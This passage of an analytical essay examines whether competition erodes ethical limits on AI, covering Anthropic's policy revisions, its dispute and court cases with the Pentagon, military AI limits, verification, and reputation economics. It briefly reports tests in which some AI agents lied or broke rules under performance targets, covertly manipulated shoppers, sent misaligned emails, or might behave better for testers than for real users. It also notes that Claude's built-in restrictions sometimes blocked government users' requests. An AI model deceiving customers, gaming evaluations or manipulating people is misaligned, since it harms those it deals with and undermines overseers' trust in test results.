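None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the case where race models predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to.

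Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without restoring the old pledge. The first revision made clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The second let the company's oversight trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The third and fourth mainly adjusted danger thresholds and reporting rules. In July, Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated research is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. The three commitments might therefore take effect later than under a broader threshold.

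This is conversion as the erosion claim describes it, by a developer that had made restraint part of its identity. It also happened before any loss, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But the promise Anthropic gave up was about its own development, and keeping it might have made the company lose the race. Anthropic kept the weapons filters that its customers encounter and promised to maintain or improve them, having found that it could run them at reasonable cost even if rivals did not.

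A company may also blame its rivals because that is easier than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

### Leaders that others copy

A frontier developer can also raise industry standards. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built filters against biological weapons. GovAI adds that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Such laws can remain in force even if the companies that inspired them become less committed.

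The timing fits Anthropic's account, but its rivals may have been responding to the same public concern. They may also have copied only the practice of publishing a framework, which costs a developer little compared with refusing customers or delaying a model.

Models with limits have still succeeded commercially. KPMG has made Claude available to its more than 276,000 employees. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days of Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use it for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In the vending machine tests, the model that earned the most never lied. But a few days of downloads are weak evidence of lasting market share, and customers may choose a constrained model because it is better at everything else.

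Suppose the quality of a developer's model makes it worth $100 a month more to a lender than the next best one, but its refusal to write misleading pitches costs the lender $60 a month. The lender will stay, but will leave if a rival without that limit narrows the quality gap to $40. The developer can keep the limit without losing this customer as long as its lead in quality is worth more than $60. During that time, an observer might conclude that the limit was good for business, even though the lender stayed because of the model's quality.

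### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The clearest evidence would come from cases where a leading developer loses its lead. If competition erodes limits, that developer is likely to loosen the ones that drive away the most customers, and other developers are likely to follow. If leaders instead set standards for the industry, the developer is likely to keep its limits, and those catching up are likely to adopt them even where no law requires it.

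Policy documents alone can't show whether competition spreads or erodes standards, because a developer can keep its wording and train a more compliant model. Researchers could instead send the same 500 requests for misleading sales pitches to every new model and track how many it refuses. Suppose the leader refuses 90 percent and its closest rival 50 percent. If the rival's rate rose to 80 percent with no new law, that would suggest that standards spread. If the leader's rate fell to 60 percent soon after the rival caught up, that would suggest erosion, especially if the leader's records showed that customers had left after refusals.

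The closest existing comparison is between newer and older models in the tests that gave agents performance targets. The newer models did not all differ from the older ones in the same direction. The tests did not record which developers were gaining or losing customers at the time, so they can't show whether competition played a part.

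## Whether ethical limits on state use of AI are a strategic disadvantage

A government that forbids its armed forces to use AI in certain ways risks more than a developer does by turning away customers. It could lose territory or its independence in a war, and no higher authority will stop its rivals from cheating or rescue it if it falls behind.

### The case for copying rivals

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. In his theory, states that protect themselves less effectively than others suffer for it, so states copy whatever works for the most successful. He expected the major powers to end up with similar weapons and even similar strategies.

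AI gives states several new practices to copy. An army that lets its AI fire without a person's approval acts sooner. An intelligence agency that may search everyone's messages has more data than one that needs a warrant for each suspect. An army can also automate more of its force if it doesn't need an operator for every weapon. With 100 operators, an army that requires one operator per drone can fly 100 drones, while an army that lets each operator supervise 20 can fly 2,000 if it can afford them.

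Such numbers can outweigh quality. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit, a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The first army's 100 drones would each have to be 400 times as effective to match 2,000 enemy drones, but only four times as effective if the second army could afford just 200.

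### Why selection among states is weak

Waltz himself noted that states die far less often than firms. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) found that about a third of the states that had existed since 1816 had disappeared, most of them through violence, but that violent state deaths almost ceased after 1945. A state that handicaps itself is therefore much more likely to lose influence than to disappear.

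The disadvantage from a limit may also be small compared with other influences on a state's power. Suppose a limit on AI makes a state's forces 5 percent less effective. If its economy grows by 3 percent a year and its rival's by 2 percent, and both spend the same share of income on defence, the state makes up the difference in about five years. There are only a handful of great powers, so differences in growth, geography and leadership can easily make the effect of a single limit hard to detect.

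States can also rely on allies' power, and some allies may insist on limits on AI use before they share intelligence or bases. Nuclear weapons protect even a state with weaker conventional forces, because an invader would risk its own cities. But this protection depends on the weapons surviving a first strike. AI that could track missile submarines would threaten it, so a limit on developing such AI could be a far greater disadvantage than most other limits.

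Governments can abandon ethical limits quickly even if competition eliminates states slowly. A government can drop a limit because it fears defeat, and it often has to guess what its rivals' AI can do. As in race models of AI development, that fear can push every side into risks it would rather avoid. Waltz's argument therefore gives more reason to expect states to imitate their rivals than to be eliminated by them.

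### Limits that help an army win

Even a commander who cared only about winning would keep some limits, such as testing automated weapons and keeping a person in control until they prove reliable, because these limits protect an army from its own weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen.

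Having humans check an AI's targets can make an army more effective. Suppose an AI proposes 100 targets, of which 80 are real. A human check catches 18 of the 20 false ones, but the delay lets five real targets escape. The army then fires 77 missiles to hit 75 real targets, instead of 100 missiles to hit 80. If missiles are scarce, the check helps the army even apart from the civilians it spares. If missiles are cheap and each escaped target can do great damage, the check makes the army less effective.

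For autonomous weapons, the disadvantage of requiring human approval depends mainly on how much time a person has to decide. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a missile may arrive within seconds and waiting for approval of each shot could lose the ship. A state gives up almost nothing by requiring approval before an attack on a building that drones have watched for a week. Jamming creates a harder case, since a drone that loses its radio link must either attack on its own or give up. Limits may also become a greater disadvantage as AI improves, because human checks will catch fewer errors but still take time.

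A state loses less against foreign rivals by limiting domestic surveillance. Suppose 3,000 foreign agents live among 300 million people, and an AI that reads everyone's messages flags 99 percent of the agents and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 agents and about 300,000 innocent people, so about one flagged person in 100 would be an agent. Human investigators would waste most of their time, although AI could greatly reduce the work of following up. A state that forbids mass surveillance can still investigate people it has specific reasons to suspect. It mostly gives up power over its own citizens, which may appeal to a government that wants to stay in office but does little to strengthen the country against others.

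Covert influence operations have often achieved little. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined a network of pro-Western fake accounts. Most posts received no more than a handful of likes or shares, and the two most-followed accounts openly declared a link to the American military. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023) found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian accounts before the 2016 American election and changes in attitudes or voting. But these campaigns mostly broadcast short messages. AI that holds long, personal conversations with millions of people could be more persuasive, in which case a state would give up more by forbidding it.

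### What restraint has cost in war

Studies of violence against civilians are the closest historical test of whether ethical limits weaken a state. If armies that harm civilians win more often, then restraint puts an army at a disadvantage.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined about 200 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was far stronger. It divided strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's forces, and indirect ones, which target the enemy's will to fight. Indirect strategies include guerrilla warfare and "barbarism", the systematic violation of the laws of war. The strong side won 76 percent of the conflicts in which both sides took the same approach, but the weak side won 63 percent of those in which they took opposite approaches.

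The 76 percent doesn't measure what barbarism achieves. It includes wars in which a strong army matched guerrillas' indirect approach by using barbarism, but also wars in which both sides fought conventionally. Arreguín-Toft also argued that barbarism can win a war while damaging the peace that follows. For example, French torture in Algeria damaged the insurgents' organisation but also reduced political support for the war.

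Jason Lyall found direct evidence that indiscriminate violence can reduce insurgent attacks in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009). Russian forces in Chechnya shelled villages between 2000 and 2005 in a partly random pattern, which Lyall attributed to a policy of harassing fire and, in some cases, to drunken soldiers. He paired shelled villages with similar villages that were not shelled and compared insurgent attacks before and after. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others.

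Condra and Shapiro (2012) reached a different result for Iraq in *Who Takes the Blame?* They followed about 100 districts week by week from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks in a district rose after coalition forces killed civilians there and fell after insurgents did. One explanation is that people give or withhold information about insurgents to punish whichever side hurt them. But the reaction against the coalition did not appear in districts with mixed populations, and the reaction against insurgents did not appear in Sunni ones.

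*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) estimates that a typical incident in which international forces killed civilians in Afghanistan led to six additional violent incidents in an average district over the next six weeks.

These findings are compatible, since shelling may suppress attacks where the army needs little help from local people and provoke them where it depends on their tips. The shelling Lyall studied was closer to random than the deaths in Iraq, but a drop in attacks from a village does not mean the army is winning the war. Dell and Querubin's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018) used the fact that an American computer program in Vietnam rounded each hamlet's security score, so nearly identical hamlets could receive different ratings and different amounts of bombing. More bombing led to more communist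 military and political activity. On balance, restraint towards civilians seems to have helped counterinsurgents at least as often as it hurt them.

*Covenants without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than others. This was true even when both sides had signed. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, counterinsurgencies and wars with expansive aims.

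That pattern suggests that leaders abandoned restraint when they thought killing civilians would help them win. The study doesn't show that they were right, because it measured how many civilians states killed, not what states gained by killing them. For AI, the main lesson is that states may abandon a limit in a long war even if it puts them at little disadvantage in peacetime. A limit on who makes a decision, such as a ban on autonomous attacks, may not change how many civilians die, so these studies can't be used to estimate how much it would disadvantage a state.

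### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI supplier can also set limits on a state's use. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

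Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The first objection is partly about effectiveness, so a ruthless but competent commander might share it. The second applies even to surveillance that works perfectly, which the Pentagon might value.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly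 on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, Axios reported. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. Critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

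Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its formal reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic's terms would restrict the military more than the law does and that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He added that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press and had questioned Claude's use during active operations. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute. He says that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

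Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The courts reached opposite conclusions:

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk under the law | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system |
| Whether Anthropic fits | No | Yes |
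| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether the process was fair | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond |
| Result | Struck down the label | Upheld the label |

The California judge, Rita Lin, also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but she thought the Pentagon's behaviour did not suggest a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

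In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that ordinary contract terms could now make a company a security risk. The majority said that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks, as quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

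The rulings also emphasise different facts. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The two limits at issue existed only in the contract. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The California ruling describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and says that Anthropic worked promptly to fix it.

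The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation already under way. Lin noted that, before Hegseth applied the label, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They argued that the Pentagon had not explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, and that it had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with its commitment to follow international law (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit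 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

The administration has not been united. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in early September that he trusted Anthropic, and Michael replied a day later that the label still stood (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### How easily a state can replace its supplier

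The Pentagon found a willing supplier within hours, but moving the work took about seven months. On 10 September, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds that the work on Maven, a Palantir system for military intelligence, had moved months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of too many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

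Officials say the military lost nothing by replacing Claude. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But Michael was defending his own decision, and Palantir is a Pentagon contractor. One official told Vincent that a task that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as AI agents and access to email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

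Nearly all the work that Claude did for the Pentagon seems to have gone to other suppliers, but how much of the refused work also did is unknown. The sources on the dispute do not show whether the military has used another model for autonomous attacks or mass surveillance of Americans, and another company's contract or model might also prevent those uses. A leakage rate that counted all of Claude's former tasks would be close to 100 percent, but it would not measure how much of the refused work went to other suppliers.

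Anthropic lost far more than the work it refused. It says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, Reuters reported. The Pentagon removed Anthropic from all its work and tried to keep its contractors away too, whereas a lender whose agent won't mislead an applicant usually loses one sale. Part of Anthropic's loss therefore came from government power rather than competition.

Competition still made Anthropic's refusal easier to ignore. If every leading developer had kept the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own model or force a developer to comply. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only as individuals. Smaller companies also saw an opportunity. In April, Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were calling small defence AI firms.

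The next refusal may be even easier to ignore. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, since another developer's model could overtake it at any time. The Pentagon's general AI portal now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A buyer with several interchangeable suppliers can quickly drop any one of them, so one developer's limit does little to constrain the buyer unless the other developers set the same limit.

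It is less clear whether the two limits would have weakened the United States. While the limits were in force, Anthropic's government customers gave it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over the limits. The appeals court was more concerned about future military operations, which it warned might fail if overly constrained AI shut down unexpectedly. Testing the model before an operation would reduce that danger but could not settle a disagreement over what the contract allows.

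### American and Chinese policy

The American military still faces some limits under "any lawful use". Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and for senior officials to review certain weapons before the military develops and fields them. But it does not ban autonomous weapons, and "appropriate" can mean very little human involvement when time is short.

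The Pentagon can change its own directives, but a supplier's limit stays in place when a new defence secretary takes office unless the supplier agrees to drop it. This makes the limit a stronger protection against misuse. It is also why the Pentagon regards the limit as a private veto over decisions that belong to an elected government.

China officially supports tighter rules than the United States does, although its definitions are narrow. In 2018, it said it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. Its definition covered only weapons that work without any human intervention, that nobody can stop once they start and that can learn on their own, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside it. In a 2021 position paper, it urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, while its armed forces were planning for what they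 call "intelligentised" warfare.

The United States and China have agreed on one limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither leader would want to hand that decision to AI. Broader commitments have been harder to reach, and neither country signed the joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

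### Whether rivals could check each other's limits

A mutual limit removes the disadvantage only if each side believes that the other is obeying it. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Nuclear treaties have worked better partly because missiles are large and few. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

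Limits on how an army uses AI are much harder to verify. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval requirement overnight. Inspectors could read the software, but neither side would want to reveal how its weapons recognise targets.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution to this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each military would keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. It would immediately give an international body a hash of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If another state later alleged that a weapon had fired on its own, the accused military would hand over only that record, and inspectors could check it against the hash.

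The hash shows that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the record was true to begin with or that the military recorded every attack. Inspectors could compare the number of hashes with the number of strikes seen from satellites or on the ground, but jamming and the chaos of battle would leave the comparison open to dispute. The method also works only after an attack, so it would not prevent a surprise violation, only allow it to be punished.

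Inspectors must detect violations faster when violators have more to gain. Suppose an army gains $2 billion a year by secretly removing human control of its weapons, and discovery would cost it $10 billion in sanctions and lost alliances. Cheating pays if the army expects to hide it for more than five years. If removing human control could decide a war in a week, no realistic inspection would be fast enough, and each side would want its own autonomous weapons ready in case the other cheated.

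Verification matters less for limits on domestic surveillance. A state that does not conduct mass surveillance of its citizens gives a foreign rival little advantage, so it can keep that limit without knowing whether the rival does the same.

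## When customers, partners and reputation reward constraint

Inspectors or enemy spies may discover that an army has secretly dropped a limit on its AI. If a lender starts selling dishonestly, its own customers may find out and take their business elsewhere. An honest lender may also attract customers who care about honesty and can recognise it.

### What a good reputation is worth

Suppose a firm earns a profit of π each year because customers trust it, and would lose all of it from next year on if they learned that it had cheated. Those future profits are worth π/r today, where r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. If the chance of discovery is q, a firm that cares only about money stays honest when its one-off gain from cheating, G, is small enough:

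G ≤ qπ/r

If the profit is $1 million a year, the chance of discovery is 50 percent and the discount rate is 10 percent, the limit is $5 million. If a firm plans to cheat every year until somebody notices, the same limit applies to its extra yearly profit, with q as the chance of discovery in any one year.

The lender that makes 1,000 loans could earn an extra $60,000 a year by hiding interest, on top of $500,000 in honest profit. If discovery would end its business, a 1.2 percent chance of discovery each year is enough to keep it honest. If discovery would cost it only a tenth of its profit, the chance has to be 12 percent.

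Competition has two opposite effects on this condition. If rivals cut the lender's honest profit from $500 to $100 per loan, the lender has less to lose, and the required chance of discovery rises from 12 to 60 percent. But competition also makes it easier for cheated customers to switch to another lender. If half of them leave instead of a tenth, the required chance falls back to 12 percent.

A firm near failure discounts the future more, because it may not survive to benefit from its reputation. If it has a 30 percent chance of closing each year whatever it does, it should add about 30 percentage points to its discount rate, r. The limit then falls from $5 million to $1.25 million.

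AI agents can lower q because each customer sees only one private conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment where an AI influenced which book shoppers chose, mostly without their noticing. When the researchers later revealed the manipulation, the share of shoppers who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. It fell by almost the same amount among shoppers who had seen an explicit disclosure during the conversation. If q is 5 percent instead of 50, the limit in the first example drops from $5 million to $500,000.

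AI can also make cheating easier to catch, because a journalist or a rival can easily pose as an applicant many times. If an agent misleads 5 percent of applicants, 100 test conversations have a 99 percent chance of including at least one misleading pitch. The lender would also find it harder to blame a single rogue salesperson, since the same agent handles all its sales. However, an agent that recognises testers could treat them better than real applicants.

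### What shoppers and employees give up for ethics

Some customers care about other people, and a firm can profit from that concern if they will pay for it. In surveys, many say they will. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, cite one in which over 75 percent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, which guarantees farmers a minimum price. More than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. Yet Fair Trade coffee made up little more than 3 percent of the retail coffee market.

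Hainmueller and colleagues tested what shoppers actually buy in two experiments in 26 American grocery stores. In one, they put either a Fair Trade label or a similar label without ethical information on two popular coffees. At the same price, the Fair Trade label raised sales by about 10 percent. Without the Fair Trade label, each 1 percent price cut raised sales of these coffees by roughly 4 percent, so the label increased sales about as much as a 2.5 percent discount, or 30 cents a pound, would have.

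In the other experiment, both coffees cost a dollar more, and a sign linked the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the cheaper coffee fell by 30 percent, and many buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee at the old price. Sales of the more expensive coffee did not fall, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of about 13 percent. Some shoppers pay for ethics, but a firm whose customers choose it for its low prices may lose many of them if it charges even a little more.

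Clothing shoppers show a similar gap between what they say and what they buy. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) note in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?* that consumers say they care deeply about sweatshops, but that the market for clothes made under fair conditions is small.

Employees may also accept less pay to work for an ethical firm. In a survey by the economist Robert Frank, most Cornell students said they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and would want many thousands of dollars more a year to switch. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) studied actual choices in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* by setting up a firm and hiring workers. Advertising the work as socially oriented attracted more productive workers. It also drew 25 percent more applicants, about the same increase as a 36 percent pay rise would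 have produced.

Those workers responded to a firm that did good, which is different from one that merely refuses to do harm. Lenders lose this advantage as AI replaces their sales staff, but an AI developer competing for scarce researchers could gain a lot from a reputation for restraint.

### AI purchases after the Pentagon dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave customers an unusually public choice between a developer that had refused a government's terms and one that had made a deal. Customers reacted most strongly in the ways that took the least effort. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's American store rose by 775 percent on 28 February, the day after OpenAI's deal, and American uninstalls rose by 295 percent. But ChatGPT had only 2 percent fewer daily users in the United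 States than a week earlier.

Claude gained more, at least relative to its size. Its American downloads rose by 37 percent on 27 February and another 51 percent the next day, while its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28 and then 25 percent. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so if 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent.

Many of Claude's new customers seem to have stayed or been replaced by others. *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned*, published by The Next Web in June 2026, cites card data in which the number of Americans paying for Claude had grown by roughly 75 percent since January. The growth continued after a spike in March.

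However, ChatGPT was losing ground before the dispute. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that its share of American daily users among the top seven chatbot apps fell from 57 to 42 percent between August 2025 and February 2026. Google's Gemini gained the most, although Google had made no comparable refusal that could attract customers. Claude had also been climbing Apple's chart since January.

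The table shows what share of American businesses on Ramp, a corporate card and invoice service, paid each developer. The figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) and *What drives AI adoption?*, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
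| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic's share grew by about 6 percentage points in March, its largest monthly gain so far, even though the Pentagon formally labelled it a supply chain risk that month. But its monthly gains had already increased from about 3 points in January to 5 in February, and the public dispute began only at the end of February. The figures show that the label did not drive away most businesses on Ramp, though they don't show that businesses chose Anthropic because of its limits.

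Ramp's data track the number of customers, not how much they spend. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so losing a few large customers could outweigh gaining thousands of small ones. Сизов (2026) adds in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that the data leave out large companies that use other providers to manage their spending.

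Some large customers did pull back. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic told a court in March that one partner had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. It also said that a financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract and that more than 100 business customers had asked about the risks of being associated with Anthropic.

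Anthropic had reason to emphasise these losses, because it was trying to prove that the label had harmed it. Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) reports that other major partners and customers said they were not changing their contracts. Anthropic still warned in October, in the filing for its stock market listing, that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

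A business and its customers may also want different things from an AI. Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to look for capable and faithful agents, but are less sure how much buyers will pay. A dishonest lender, for example, would want a faithful agent to be willing to mislead loan applicants.

Recent purchases give little sign that businesses avoid less constrained models. One version of SpaceXAI's Grok broke the rules more often than any other model in the tests with performance targets. In October, the share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, a larger gain than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Buyers of both Grok and Claude may have been responding to quality or price.

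Price could matter even more for AI that deals with the public. Customer service and support rose from 0.8 percent of classified AI spending on Ramp in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian expects these departments to favour cheaper, faster models. A developer could therefore find it hard to charge extra for honesty in the jobs where an agent has the most chances to mislead people.

### How a known constraint wins a trade

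A constraint can also pay if it persuades someone to trade who otherwise would not. Suppose an applicant gains $100 from an honest loan and loses $200 from a misleading one. The lender earns $500 from an honest loan and $560 from a misleading one:

| | Agent sells honestly | Agent hides the interest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant applies | Applicant +$100, lender +$500 | Applicant −$200, lender +$560 |
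| Applicant stays away | Both $0 | Both $0 |

If the agent is free to choose, it earns more by hiding the interest from anyone who applies. A wary applicant expects this and stays away, so the lender earns nothing. If the applicant knows that the agent cannot hide the interest, the right-hand column is ruled out and the loan goes ahead. The lender then earns $500 instead of nothing, so the constraint is worth $500. With an applicant who suspects nothing, the lender could have earned $560 by hiding the interest, so the same constraint costs it $60.

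Frank (1987) applied this reasoning to people in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* Some joint ventures succeed only if neither partner cheats when cheating would go unnoticed. A person with a conscience is a good partner for such a venture, but others need some way to recognise the conscience, such as a blush when the person lies. If everyone could recognise it perfectly, honest people would work only with one another and do better than the dishonest, but the dishonest would do better if anyone could easily fake the signs. When the signs are imperfect, both types can survive.

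Language models don't blush when they lie, and a dishonest agent can sound as sincere in writing as an honest one. But a tester can question a copy of an AI thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human business partner.

Owners who care only about profit may still gain by giving an agent a different goal. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who decide how much to reward managers for sales as well as profit. Suppose two firms can each make a product for $100 a unit, and the market price is $130 minus $1 for every unit they sell between them. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns $100 in profit. If one owner also rewards sales and the rival knows it, the first owner's firm makes 15 units and the rival cuts back to 7.5. The first firm then earns $112.50 and the rival earns $56.25.

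The rival's owner has the same incentive. If both reward sales, each firm makes 12 units and earns only $72. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms with somewhat different products compete on price, owners instead prefer managers who care less about sales and keep prices high. A visible commitment can therefore be profitable without being ethical. An owner might gain as much from an agent known to be ruthless as from one known to be honest, depending on how others respond.

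An honest agent might also receive fewer misaligned emails, since agents in the vending simulation were more likely to send one after receiving one.

### When nobody can see the constraint

Suppose applicants can't tell which lenders have constrained agents, but know what fraction do. With the payoffs above, they apply only if more than two-thirds of lenders are honest. As long as people apply, dishonest lenders earn $60 more per loan than honest ones and grow faster. Once the honest share falls below two-thirds, people stop applying to all lenders, including the honest ones.

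*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models people who meet at random and act on their own preferences, while only their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, an outcome can last only if it is efficient, like mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If preferences are hidden, an outcome can last only if no one could earn more by changing only their own action, which in the prisoner's dilemma leaves mutual defection.

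Cooperators can benefit from being even slightly visible to each other. If they cooperate only when they recognise each other, they lose nothing against everyone else, so they can sometimes spread in a population of defectors.

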